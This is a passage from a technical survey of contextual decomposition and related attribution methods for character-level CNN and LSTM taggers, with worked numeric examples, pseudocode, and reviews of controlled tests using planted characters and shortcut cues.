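A letter's contribution to one class also does not show how much the letter helped to decide between classes. If the *r* added 1.83 to both "singular" and "plural", it would not affect which of the two the network predicted. Murdoch and colleagues, whose networks had only two classes, plotted the difference between a phrase's two class scores. They observed that this difference was essentially the same as either score alone, up to a factor of two. That shortcut does not work for a feature with three or more values, such as Spanish gender (feminine, masculine and NA). Such a feature requires comparing the contributions to each class, as Godin and colleagues do for the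 verb *gusta* ("likes").

The BiLSTM's class scores split in the same way, so the group can calculate Wⱼ·β for both architectures and compare which letters each one used.

### The procedure in pseudocode

The following function returns the contribution of a set S to a class j. `share` is the six-order average L(β), and n is the filter width.

```
contribution(word, S, j):
    for each filter f with weights W, bias b and width n:
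        for each window start t:
            beta  = sum of W[i]·x[t+i], i = 0..n-1, t+i in S
            gamma = sum of W[i]·x[t+i], i = 0..n-1, t+i not in S
            relevant[t]  = share(beta, gamma, b)
            remaining[t] = ReLU(beta + gamma + b) - relevant[t]
        p = the t with the highest relevant[t] + remaining[t]
        B[f] = relevant[p]
        G[f] = remaining[p]
    return sum over f of classweight[j][f] * B[f]
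```

The function computes the remaining part by subtraction, so that part includes the bias's share. The list G isn't needed to compute the result, but adding the weighted sum of G and the output bias to the result should reproduce the network's own class score. This is an easy check on an implementation, although it can't detect a wrong division between the two parts.

### Sets of letters and their interactions

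The three-letter word has seven non-empty sets of characters. With the class weight of 2, they score as follows:

| Set | Pooled β | Contribution to the class |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0 | 0 |
| r | 0.917 | 1.83 |
| o | 1.917 | 3.83 |
| k, r | 0.917 | 1.83 |
| k, o | 1.917 | 3.83 |
| o, r | 2.75 | 5.50 |
| k, o, r | 2.75 | 5.50 |

Adding the *k* never changes a score. The set of all three letters scores 5.50, but the filter adds only 5 to the class score because its bias contributes −0.50.

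The pair {o, r} gets 2.75 before weighting, slightly less than 2.83, the sum of the two letters' separate shares, so the interaction is −0.083, or −0.167 after weighting. The bias alone causes this difference. When S contains both letters, they form one summand of 3, and γ is zero. The bias comes before that summand in half of the orders and lowers the pair's share by 0.5 each time, an average loss of 0.25. Scored separately, the two letters lose only 0.083 each.

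CD's interaction does not distinguish the original filter, which responds to either letter, from one that responds only to the two together. Setting the bias to −2.5 produces the second filter. Then *o* alone gives 2 − 2.5 and *r* alone 1 − 2.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, but together they give 0.5. CD assigns 1.167 to *o*, 0.667 to *r* and 1.75 to the pair, so the interaction is −0.083, the same as for the original filter.

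This is no accident of the chosen numbers. If two letters with positive terms o and r fill a window, and the filter has a bias of zero or less, the interaction before weighting is

⅙ · [min(|b|, o + r) − min(|b|, o) − min(|b|, r)]

which is never positive. Only a negative class weight could make the contribution to the class positive. The averaging over orders explains why. In some of the orders, *r* joins after *o*, so the single score of *r* already contains part of what the two letters achieve together, and likewise for *o*. Subtracting the single scores from the pair's score then removes the joint effect.

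In an LSTM, interaction scores also include the products of two words' contributions in the gates. A CNN has no such products, so its interaction scores depend entirely on how CD divides the ReLU's output. The 2018 paper presents CD as a way to trace decisions to sets of characters and the interactions between them. For the CNN, the joint score of a set is meaningful, but subtracting the individual characters' scores from it is a poor test of whether the filters' response depends on the characters appearing together.

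Two letters can have a nonzero interaction only if the winning window of at least one filter contains both. The widest filters cover six characters, so letters more than five positions apart have zero interaction. In *económicas*, for example, the score of the set containing the initial *e* and final *s* is the sum of their two scores. The BiLSTM has no such limit, since its memory can combine letters from anywhere in the word.

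### Ties between windows

The pooling rule works only when a single window has the highest output. Godin and colleagues give no rule for ties.

Some ties are unavoidable, because a filter of width 1 gives the same output for every copy of a letter. *Kronor* has two *o*s, so if such a filter has its highest output at an *o*, the *o* in the stem ties with the *o* in the ending. The program gives all the credit to whichever position it picks, so the plural ending gets credit only if the program picks the second *o*. The sum of the parts is correct either way.

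Only 25 of the 525 filters have width 1, and wider filters tie only when a longer run of letters repeats, so ties probably have little effect on most scores. They could still reverse the ranking of two character sets with nearly equal scores, and the group's evaluation relies on such rankings.

When a filter's output is zero everywhere, all positions tie for the maximum. If the bias in the example were −4, both windows would have a negative sum and an output of 0. The share of *r* would be 0 in the window (k, o), which does not contain it. In the window (o, r), averaging over the six orders would give *r* a share of 0.5 and the remaining part −0.5. The contribution of *r* would thus depend on an arbitrary choice between the two windows, even though the filter adds nothing to the class score.

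An implementation could avoid this by setting both parts to zero whenever a filter's pooled output is zero, which would keep their sum correct. For ties between repeated letters, it could average β and γ over the tied positions, which would also preserve the sum and give each *o* half the credit. Neither change is part of the published algorithm.

### What a full search costs

As with LSTMs, each set of letters needs its own decomposed pass, so computation grows with the number of sets. A word of L letters has 2ᴸ − 1 non-empty sets, or 63 for *kronor*, 1,023 for the ten-letter *económicas* and 32,767 for a fifteen-letter word. If sets can also include the boundary marks, the ten-letter word has 4,095.

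Fixing the size of the set considerably reduces the number of possible sets. Ten letters form 45 pairs, of which 9 are adjacent, and 120 triples, of which 8 are consecutive. When Godin and colleagues compared the taggers with linguists' segmentations, they considered only sets as large as the segment the linguist marked. They searched sets of every size to find the letters that count most strongly for and against the feminine gender in 462 Spanish words ending in *a*.

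For the CNN, most of the work does not need to be repeated for each character set S. Max-pooling selects the same windows for every set, so one ordinary pass through the network can locate them, and the ReLU output needs to be split into relevant and irrelevant parts only there. A filter of width n covers n characters, each either in S or not, so its relevant part can take at most 2ⁿ different values for a given word. All 525 filters together require calculating and storing at most 16,050 values. The score of any set is then a weighted sum of 525 stored values, one per filter.

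A separate full pass for each of the 1,023 sets would instead split a ReLU's output about 4.65 million times, because the filters have 4,550 windows in total on a ten-letter word with its two boundary marks. Godin and colleagues do not describe this shortcut, and it isn't necessary for words this short. It would help with long Finnish words, or with a search through every set in a large vocabulary. The number of weighted sums still doubles with each extra letter, but each sum takes little compute.

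A similar saving isn't possible with the BiLSTM, because its β and γ at each letter depend on those carried over from earlier letters. Changing the set therefore changes the calculation at every later step.

### The published code

Godin and colleagues released their implementation with the paper. It uses Python 3.5 and PyTorch 0.4.0. One part trains a CNN or BiLSTM tagger on Finnish, Spanish or Swedish, and can also train and decompose models for the other languages in Universal Dependencies. The user must download the annotated sentences separately. Another part decomposes the CNN, repeats the comparison with the linguists' segmentations, and includes a short example that calculates the contributions for a word.

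The program is small, with 639 lines and 29 functions in 8 files, according to kandi's *ContextualDecomposition-NLP*, an automatically generated profile of the code. The profile also lists no declared licence, which would make the code harder to reuse in other software. Such profiles should be adequate for counting lines, but they are unreliable on anything that requires judgment, such as this one's claim that the code has no bugs.

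Among the main functions, kandi lists one that decomposes "three components". This fits the three summands β, γ and b, but the description does not give the order in which the function adds them, which is needed to reproduce the scores. The window (o, r) provides a simple test. With a ReLU and β = 1, γ = 2 and b = −0.5, a function that averages over all orders returns 0.917, 1.917 and −0.333, while one that always puts the bias first returns 0.75, 1.75 and 0.

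## Analysis of the rules: what is exact and what is chosen

Both sets of test values for the window (o, r) add up to the filter's output of 2.5, so the total doesn't determine whether the *r* should get 0.917 or 0.75. Across the whole network, β, γ and the output bias likewise always sum to the class score, but the size of each part depends on rules that people chose.

The sources state the rules and test them on trained networks. The numbers in the worked examples below come from applying the published equations to invented values for one or two filters, unless a source is named.

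### Why the sum is always right

If a program calculates β after the ReLU by any formula and then sets γ to the filter's output minus β, the two parts add up to the output by construction. Pooling copies both from the same window and the last layer is a weighted sum, so the class score is also correct. Even a formula that gave every set of letters a share of 100 would pass a check of these sums. In the window (o, r), γ would be −97.5.

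Saphra and Lopez therefore checked only the sum when they measured a very small error in LSTMs. They don't report the size of the error in the split, although they call that error crucial to their own interaction measure.

The choices concern only the filter's bias, the ReLU and pooling. If the bias is zero and all the letters' terms are positive, every rule discussed here gives each letter its own term. The rules give different results when some terms are negative and cancel others.

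### The rules of generalized CD

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, extended CD to convolutional networks at about the same time as the Ghent group. Their first version followed the LSTM rules and was similar to Godin and colleagues' algorithm. It did not perform well on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they changed two rules. They call the result generalized CD and use its scores to cluster inputs into a hierarchy.

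One change concerns the bias, which generalized CD divides in proportion to the absolute size of the two parts. If Wβ and Wγ are the weighted sums of the parts from the layer below, then

β′ = Wβ + b · |Wβ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

γ′ = Wγ + b · |Wγ| / (|Wβ| + |Wγ|)

In the window (o, r), the *r* contributes 1 and the *o* contributes 2, so the *r* gets a third of the −0.5 bias. This gives β′ = 0.833 and γ′ = 1.667.

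The other change replaces the average over orders at the ReLU. Generalized CD applies the ReLU to β′ alone and leaves the rest of the output to γ:

β″ = ReLU(β′)

γ″ = ReLU(β′ + γ′) − ReLU(β′)

The pooling rule is the same as in the Ghent algorithm. The bias rule also applies to fully connected layers, including the last one, so generalized CD divides the output bias instead of keeping it separate.

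A clear advantage of these rules is that when S contains the whole input, γ is zero at every layer and β equals the class score. The Ghent rules give the three letters in the earlier example a combined score of 5.50, although the filter added only 5 to the class score. Generalized CD gives them 5 plus the output bias.

The evidence for the two changes is heat maps for VGG-16, a deep image network. Singh and colleagues compared the original rules, each change alone, and both changes together on images that the network had classified correctly. Dividing the bias made the maps less noisy. The new ReLU rule prevented very large scores in areas that they thought should not have influenced the prediction. With both changes, the maps looked sensible and the scores were reasonable in size.

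This is fairly weak evidence, because a network may really use an area that a person would ignore. For example, the same paper describes a network that relied partly on a hockey player's skates to recognize a puck. The size of the scores is a better argument, because a huge β must cancel against an almost equally huge γ of the opposite sign, and we then learn little about the prediction from either number.

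The group also reports that the changes had no large effect on its smaller models, which classified movie reviews and handwritten digits. The Ghent tagger has only one convolutional layer, so it is closer in depth to these models than to VGG-16. The failure on ImageNet is therefore a reason to test the Ghent rules on the tagger, but it does not show that they fail on the tagger.

### The same filter under different rules

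The following table gives the share of S after the ReLU. The first row is the window (o, r) with S = {r}.

| β | γ | Bias | Output | All orders | Bias first | Generalized CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, where the letters all push the output in the same direction, the rules give similar results. In the second row, the chosen letters and the others cancel exactly, leaving only the bias of 0.5. All three rules assign S more than the filter's entire output, and generalized CD assigns it 4.5 times the output. The remaining part offsets the excess and is −0.67, −0.75 and −1.75 respectively.

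In the third row, the chosen letters lower the output from 3 to 1. For example, suppose a filter for plural endings gets 3 from the final *s* of *país* and −2 from the *í* before it. Averaging gives the *í* a share of −1, so the reader can see that it counted against the plural. Generalized CD gives it 0 at the ReLU, which removes this negative evidence from its score. The suppression still affects γ, but a reader who looks only at the score of the *í* will miss it.

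With a bias of zero, generalized CD measures the effect of adding S before any other letter, while averaging takes the mean of the effects of adding S first and adding it last. Adding the *í* first has no effect because the ReLU's output is already zero.

Coming first is sometimes the better choice. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes the smaller of two positive inputs, and two filters of a character CNN can do the same. Suppose the first filter responds only to the first letter and outputs 3. The second filter receives 3 from the first letter and −2 from the second, so it outputs 1. With class weights of 1 and −1, the class score is 3 − 1 = 2. Setting either letter's terms to zero would reduce the score to zero, so the positive score requires both letters.

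| Set | Averaging | Generalized CD |
|---|---|---|
| First letter | 1 | 0 |
| Second letter | 1 | 0 |
| Both letters | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | 0 | 2 |

Averaging divides the credit fairly but detects no interaction. Generalized CD shows that neither letter has an effect by itself and that the whole score comes from the pair, so it is more useful here for finding letters that work only in combination.

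However, the interaction can be zero even when a filter responds only to two letters together. The filter with a bias of −2.5 from the previous section responds only when *o* and *r* occur together, but generalized CD gives the *o* 0.333, the *r* 0.167 and the pair 0.5, so the interaction is zero. This happens whenever two letters with positive terms fill a window and the bias is negative, because dividing the bias proportionally makes the two single scores add up to the score of the pair.

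The last row of the table shows a filter whose output is zero. Averaging still gives +1 to the chosen letters and −1 to the others, and generalized CD gives +2 and −2. In the tagger, these shares usually don't reach the class score, because pooling selects a window with a positive output if there is one. They reach it only if the filter outputs zero at every position, so that all windows tie.

In a deep network, silent units can pass on such shares through more layers, which may have contributed to the noise in the ImageNet maps. But this can't explain why the new ReLU rule helped, since that rule gives the silent filter's letters larger shares than averaging does. With a bias of zero, S never gets a smaller share under generalized CD than under averaging. The improvement must come from how shares combine over many layers. Singh and colleagues show this effect in pictures but do not derive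 it.

### A near tie in pooling

Both sets of rules give all the credit to the window with the highest value, even if another window is almost as high. Suppose a filter outputs 3.0 in one window from the letters in S alone and 2.9 in another window from the other letters alone, and the bias is zero. The pooled output is 3.0. CD credits all of it to S and none to the other letters, although removing S would lower the output by only 0.1.

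One could instead apply the average over orders to the whole filter, including its pooling step:

| Order | Share of S | Share of the other letters |
|---|---|---|
| S first | 3.0 | 0 |
| Other letters first | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Average | 1.55 | 1.45 |

These shares also add up to 3.0, and they change gradually when the letters' terms change. If the value for S fell from 3.0 to 2.8, its averaged share would fall from 1.55 to 1.40. Under CD, its share would fall from 3.0 to 0, although the filter's output would drop only from 3.0 to 2.9.

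A near tie of this kind is most likely in a word whose stem contains almost the same letters as its ending. CD then correctly shows which stretch of letters supplied the pooled value, but it does not show that the word contained a good substitute. Averaging over the whole filter would reveal the substitute and take only a little more computation, because it only requires running the filter on S alone and on the other letters alone, in addition to the full word.

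### What a missing letter is

Averaging over orders compares a filter's sum with and without a letter, so it requires a definition of a missing letter. CD sets a missing letter's term to zero. For the first layer, this is the same as replacing the letter's embedding with 50 zeros, the method used for occlusion in the previous section.

The blank's zero embedding need not match that of any letter. Godin and colleagues initialized all embeddings with random values between −0.01 and 0.01, so a character that never occurred in training would still have an embedding close to zero. The blank therefore resembles an unknown character more than an empty space. This is a reasonable baseline, but it is a choice that affects the scores.

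To see this, add the same 50 numbers to every character's embedding and adjust each filter's bias to cancel the effect. As long as characters fill every window, with no zero padding, the network gives every word the same class scores as before. For the window (o, r), the terms might change as follows:

| | Term of *o* | Term of *r* | Bias | Output | Averaged share of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
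| Original network | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.917 |
| Shifted embeddings | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Two taggers can thus make the same prediction for every word and still have different CD scores. Measuring each letter's embedding from the average embedding, rather than from zero, would remove this difference, because the average shifts with the embeddings. The scores would then describe what a letter adds compared with an average letter.

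### Dependence on the rest of the word

The size of β also depends on inputs outside S, as the tanh example for LSTMs showed. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) object to this dependence in both the original CD and generalized CD in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. They want to use interaction scores to study how the meaning of a phrase arises from its parts. If the separate score of one part already includes effects of the other, subtracting it gives the wrong interaction score. They therefore require that a phrase keep the same score in every context.

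Neither version of CD meets this condition. In the original, γ appears in the average over orders at each activation function. In generalized CD, γ affects how much of the bias goes to β. In the following example, the chosen letters always contribute 2 and the bias is 0.5, while the contribution of the other letters varies.

| γ | Share of S, all orders | Share of S, generalized CD |
|---|---|---|
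| 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 1.17 | 2.25 |
| −10 | 1 | 2.08 |

The averaged share varies by a factor of two, and the share under generalized CD varies by about a fifth. In a CNN, the share also depends on which window wins, under both sets of rules.

Jin and colleagues propose to average over many contexts. Their Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) uses a language model trained on the same texts to replace the words around a phrase with other plausible words. At each activation function σ, it records the value of γ for every sampled context and computes

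β′ = average of [σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)]

Suppose β is 2, the bias is zero, and three sampled contexts give γ values of −3, −1 and 1. Adding β to γ raises the ReLU's output by 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so β′ is the average, 1. If the sampled contexts represent all possible ones, S gets 1 in each of them, whereas CD would give it 1, 1.5 and 2. A second method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), blanks the phrase in each sampled sentence and averages the change in the network's final score. It needs no access to the network's layers.

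In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples of the ten words next to each phrase. They tested the methods on LSTMs and on BERT, a larger pretrained language network, using movie reviews, Yelp reviews and TACRED, a collection of sentences labelled with relations such as "siblings". Like Murdoch and colleagues, they measured how well the words' scores correlated with the coefficients of a linear bag-of-words model. "Corpus average", a simpler version of their approach, takes contexts from existing sentences instead of generating them.

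| | Movies, LSTM | Movies, BERT | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, BERT | TACRED, LSTM | TACRED, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CD | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Generalized CD | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Corpus average | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

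SCD improves on the original CD in every case, slightly on the LSTMs and a lot on BERT. For phrases in movie reviews, the correlation with human ratings rises from 0.47 to 0.57 on the LSTM and from 0.31 to 0.60 on BERT. When asked which explanations made them trust a model more, people also preferred the sampled ones, ranking SCD above the original CD on the TACRED LSTM and SOC above generalized CD on the movie-review BERT.

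The bag-of-words comparison again favours scores that ignore context, and therefore sampling. The corpus average has the highest correlation in four of the six columns, which suggests that averaging by itself raises the correlation. Jin and colleagues also averaged the scores over all movie-review test sentences. SCD's lead over the original CD then shrank from 0.09 to 0.04 on the LSTM and from 0.31 to 0.20 on BERT, where it is still large.

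SCD also differs from CD by considering only what a phrase adds when it comes last, and part of the gain could come from that change. But Jin and colleagues found that sampled contexts worked much better than blanked ones, so some of the gain clearly comes from sampling.

Of the two older methods in the table, generalized CD does much worse than the original on all three LSTMs. This is surprising because Singh and colleagues had seen little effect in their small movie-review model. One possible cause is the activation rule, which Jin and colleagues write as β′ = σ(β) for any activation function. Applied literally to a sigmoid gate, this rule gives a phrase a contribution of 0.5 even if β is zero. A ReLU avoids the problem because ReLU(0) is 0, so the poor LSTM results are weak evidence against using generalized CD on the character CNN.

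Whether β should vary with the rest of the word depends on what one wants to explain. Jin and colleagues describe their approach as global explanation, which reveals a model's average behaviour. Averaging over many Spanish words would be a good way to measure how strongly a final *s* usually indicates the plural.

For a single prediction, it can be useful that β depends on the other letters in the word. In the invented filter for *país*, the *s* contributes 3 and the *í* contributes −2. Averaging over orders gives the *s* a share of 2 here, but 3 in a word whose other letters don't suppress the filter. The lower share reflects the effect of the *í* in *país*, which an average over sampled words would hide. But β is then the share of the *s* in this particular word, not the contribution of the *s* alone, so comparing it across words mixes differences in the letter's role with differences in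 its surroundings.

### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT involves the same choices as CD but makes some of them more explicit. The user must pick a reference input, and the contributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence. DeepLIFT assigns no contribution to the bias, because the bias is the same for the actual input and the reference.

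It offers two rules for activation functions. The Rescale rule multiplies all contributions by one factor, the change in output divided by the change in input. The RevealCancel rule is the one mentioned earlier, which groups terms by sign and averages over two orders. With a blank reference, and with each letter's term treated as one input, they give the chosen letters these shares in the four cases from before:

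| β | γ | Bias | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When β and γ have opposite signs, RevealCancel gives the same shares as CD with the bias first, because its calculation also starts from the bias. Of the rules here, only Rescale assigns zero to the letters of a silent filter.

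Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, LRP's original rules equal gradient times input up to a scaling factor. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) reports, crediting Ancona and colleagues, that the Rescale rule also coincides with gradient times input and simple LRP if the reference is zero and the activation function passes through the origin.

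That equivalence can't hold for filters with a nonzero bias. In the window (o, r), gradient times input assigns 1 to the *r* and 2 to the *o*, for a total of 3, but the output is only 2.5. Rescale assigns them 0.83 and 1.67. Shrikumar and colleagues make the same point with a ReLU whose bias is −10. When its input rises just above 10, gradient times input jumps from 0 to more than 10, although the output is still close to zero.

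DeepLIFT and LRP score all inputs in one backward pass but, unlike CD, they do not give a set of letters its own score. Murdoch and colleagues saw this as the main difference between CD and earlier decompositions of convolutional networks, which scored only single pixels.

Max-pooling is also a problem for DeepLIFT. Shrikumar and colleagues list how best to pass importance through a maximum, other than by using gradients, as an open question. Unless inputs tie, the gradient passes only to the largest one, so it has the same weakness as CD when two windows are nearly equal.

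They also compared their two activation rules on networks. RevealCancel did better than Rescale on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. In a simulated DNA task, where the network had to detect two short patterns in sequences of 200 letters, they got less noise by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the fully connected layer. They think this is because a convolutional filter that doesn't activate may have received only noise, and Rescale gives such a filter's inputs no credit. The DNA network is more similar to the character tagger than the digit network is, since it also applies convolutional filters to letters. But it averages over positions instead of taking the maximum, so it has no pooling step that discards the windows where a filter doesn't activate.

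## Controlled tests with a known answer

Every rule for dividing a class score gives the correct total, so the algebra in the previous section can't be used to tell which division is right. One way to check a division is to arrange in advance which character a network will rely on and see whether CD picks it out. Godin and colleagues did this by planting an artificial character in Spanish words.

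### A planted character

The group trained a CNN to decide whether a word is singular or plural. They put the artificial character in front of each singular word with probability p, and in front of each plural word with probability 1 − p. They lowered p from 1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The character is enough to classify any word at p = 1, when only singular words begin with it, but gives no information about the class at p = 0.5, when it is equally common in both.

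The test set had 112 word-label pairs. The group put the character in front of every singular word in it and used CD to score each character separately. They counted how often the planted character had the highest score in its word, and how often the real singular ending did.

At p = 1, the network classified all the singular words correctly, and the planted character always had the highest score. As p fell, credit moved from the planted character to the real ending. At p = 0.5, the planted character was irrelevant and CD credited other letters. Godin and colleagues plot the percentages for the steps between p = 1 and p = 0.5 but do not list them.

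The result at p = 1 is far above chance, since a random guess in an eight-letter word with one extra character would be right one time in nine. The result at p = 0.5 is a useful control because a method that simply favoured unusual characters would still have ranked the planted character first.

Between these two extremes, the right answer depends on how reliable the real ending is. At p = 0.9, the presence of the planted character makes the odds of "singular" nine times higher and its absence makes them nine times lower, so adding it to a word should multiply the odds by 81. With two classes, the difference between the class scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. In a well-calibrated network, adding the character should therefore raise that difference by ln 81, or about 4.39.

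| p | Change in the odds | Expected change in the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |
| 0.9 | × 81 | 4.39 |
| 0.8 | × 16 | 2.77 |
| 0.7 | × 5.4 | 1.69 |
| 0.6 | × 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | × 1 | 0 |

An ending that multiplies the odds by 20 adds 3.00 to the log-odds. It should therefore rank below the planted character at p = 0.9 and above it at p = 0.8. Godin and colleagues recorded only which character ranked first, so their experiment does not test whether CD's scores are the right size.

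A strong cue also makes it fairly easy to rank the planted character first. Suppose a filter of width 1 receives 4 from that character and has a bias of −0.5. CD gives the character a share of 3.75, the version with the bias first and generalized CD both give it 3.5, and gradient times input gives it 4. All of these rules give the other letters nothing from this filter, so the experiment helps little in choosing between them. Godin and colleagues did not run occlusion or any other rival method for comparison.

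Using singular words makes it less clear how the planted character competed with the real ending. The group chose them because Spanish singulars have various endings, whereas *s* marks the plural. But a noun such as *casa* ("house") is recognizably singular mainly because no *s* follows, and CD can't attribute a prediction to a missing letter. In plural words, the planted character would have competed with one strong, visible cue, the final *s*.

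Godin and colleagues conclude that the network learns any clear character-level pattern and that CD attributes it to the correct character. The experiment supports this for a single strong character that works on its own, in one language and for one grammatical feature. It does not test the BiLSTM or a cue made of two characters, although CD's main advantage over simpler methods is that it can score sets of characters.

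### Addition and subtraction in an LSTM

Arras and colleagues tested the LSTM version of CD on arithmetic, where the correct attribution is a number rather than a rank. Each input is a sequence of number pairs. Two of the pairs contain a relevant number followed by zero, and the rest contain zero followed by a number to be ignored. One set of LSTMs learned to add the two relevant numbers, and another learned to subtract the later one from the earlier. A perfect explanation would give each relevant number a score proportional to its value, with the sign reversed for the number subtracted, and give everything else zero.

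The LSTMs had one hidden unit and 17 parameters. Arras and colleagues trained them on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. They kept 50 networks per task, each with a validation mean squared error below 0.0001, so mistakes by the networks can't explain a poor attribution.

On addition, CD was almost perfect. Its scores had a correlation of 99.997% with each of the two numbers, and 99.92% of the total score (ignoring signs) went to them. On subtraction it failed:

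| Method (subtraction) | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect explanation | 100% | −100% | 100% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Gradient times input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| LRP, no credit to gates | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |

CD's average correlation with the first number had the wrong sign. The results varied greatly between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points for that correlation. The two relevant scores should add up to the network's output, but their sum had a mean squared error of 0.05. Since the numbers lie between 0.5 and 1, an explanation that always gave both numbers a score of zero would have a lower error, about 0.04.

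A programming error in CD is an unlikely cause. Arras and colleagues found that the published LSTM code included an extra step when scoring a single input. They corrected this before the tests, and the correction improved CD's results in all their experiments.

In their own explanation, an LSTM can add numbers without regard to their order, but to subtract them it must use its gates to track which came first. They suggest that these gates saturate close to 0 or 1, which makes CD's linearization inaccurate, but they did not test this.

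An invented example shows how such an error could arise. Suppose that the current number adds 6 to the input of a gate, the earlier numbers add −12 and the bias is 0. The gate's value is σ(−6), or 0.0025, so it is almost closed. If CD adds the bias first, it splits this value into 0.5 for the bias, 0.25 for the current number and −0.7475 for the earlier ones. If the current number supplies new content of 0.8, the relevant part β receives 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.6, and the remaining part γ receives −0.598. Their sum, 0.002, is correct, but CD has given the current number a large score for content that the gate blocked.

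Saturated gates do no harm if their values never change. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several LSTMs by hand so that their workings were fully known. One of them determines whether a string contains more *a*s than *b*s. It adds 0.46 to its memory for each *a*, subtracts 0.46 for each *b* and keeps its gates fully open. Hao did not test CD, but applying its formulas to this network for the string *aaab* gives each *a* a score of 0.36 and the *b* a score of −0.29, which are sensible values. The trouble in subtraction therefore probably comes from gates that the inputs open and close.

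Arras and colleagues conclude that CD and occlusion are "not reliable". They regard the arithmetic test as a minimum requirement for methods that explain recurrent networks, even though CD did well when they deleted words from movie reviews. This is a serious objection for LSTMs, because a method that fails with one hidden unit and a known formula can't be assumed to work in a larger network.

The objection may not apply to the character CNN, which has no gates or memory. In an LSTM, a wrong split at one step enters the calculation at the next. The CNN's single ReLU layer can also produce shares that cancel, but pooling usually discards them.

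However, the Ghent group's BiLSTM has gates. When CD credits different letters in the two taggers, the networks may really differ, or CD may have split the BiLSTM's score badly. The planted-character experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it included only the CNN.

### Planted words and names

Later researchers planted cues in whole texts to compare attribution methods. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added made-up words to movie reviews and to Wikipedia comments with labels for toxicity. They used three kinds of cue:

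- **Single token:** one made-up word determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the word determines the label only if another made-up word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the label depends on which of two made-up words comes first.

They also planted one word of a two-word cue in some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the networks had to learn the combination.

Bastings and colleagues tested more carefully than the Ghent group whether the networks used the cues. They built test sets in which every text contained a planted cue and the label matched that cue, regardless of the rest of the text. Networks trained with the cues classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly, while networks trained without them got 50%. In the Ghent group's Spanish experiment, the real endings still indicated the label, so a network could have classified many words correctly without using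 the planted character, even at p = 1.

For each text, Bastings and colleagues took the top-ranked word, or the top two for a two-word cue, and measured what fraction of these were planted. The following figures are for an LSTM on the longer of their two collections of movie reviews:

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
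| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on altered copies of a text. All four methods found the single word almost every time, but all did much worse when two words determined the label. CD was not among the methods tested. Its perfect result at p = 1 in the Spanish experiment is comparable to the results in the table's first column. Since the four methods did much worse with two words, CD's result is weak evidence that it can find cues with two parts.

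A method's success also depended on the network. On the same reviews, the L2 norm of the gradient scored 0.99, 0.87 and 0.96 with BERT, while gradient times input scored 0.59, 0.35 and 0.50. Good results for CD in one architecture are therefore weak evidence that it will work well in another.

Godin and colleagues varied how reliable their cue was, but not how common it was. If half the words are singular, half of all words contain the planted character at every value of p. Most accidental cues in real data are much rarer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, varied both by planting actors' names in movie reviews, with one name associated with positive reviews and another with negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify the reviews.

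When only 0.3% of the training reviews contained a planted name, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original actor to 54% with the actor associated with negative reviews. When 1% of them did, the model misclassified every review with a misleading actor. In another experiment, with rarer names, a name that matched its usual label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

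Eshuijs and colleagues also used a stricter control than an uninformative character. They put either the planted name or a random name in the same place in a review and checked whether an attribution method gave the two names clearly different scores. LIME and a new method based on the model's attention heads separated the names better than integrated gradients did. This study did not include CD either.

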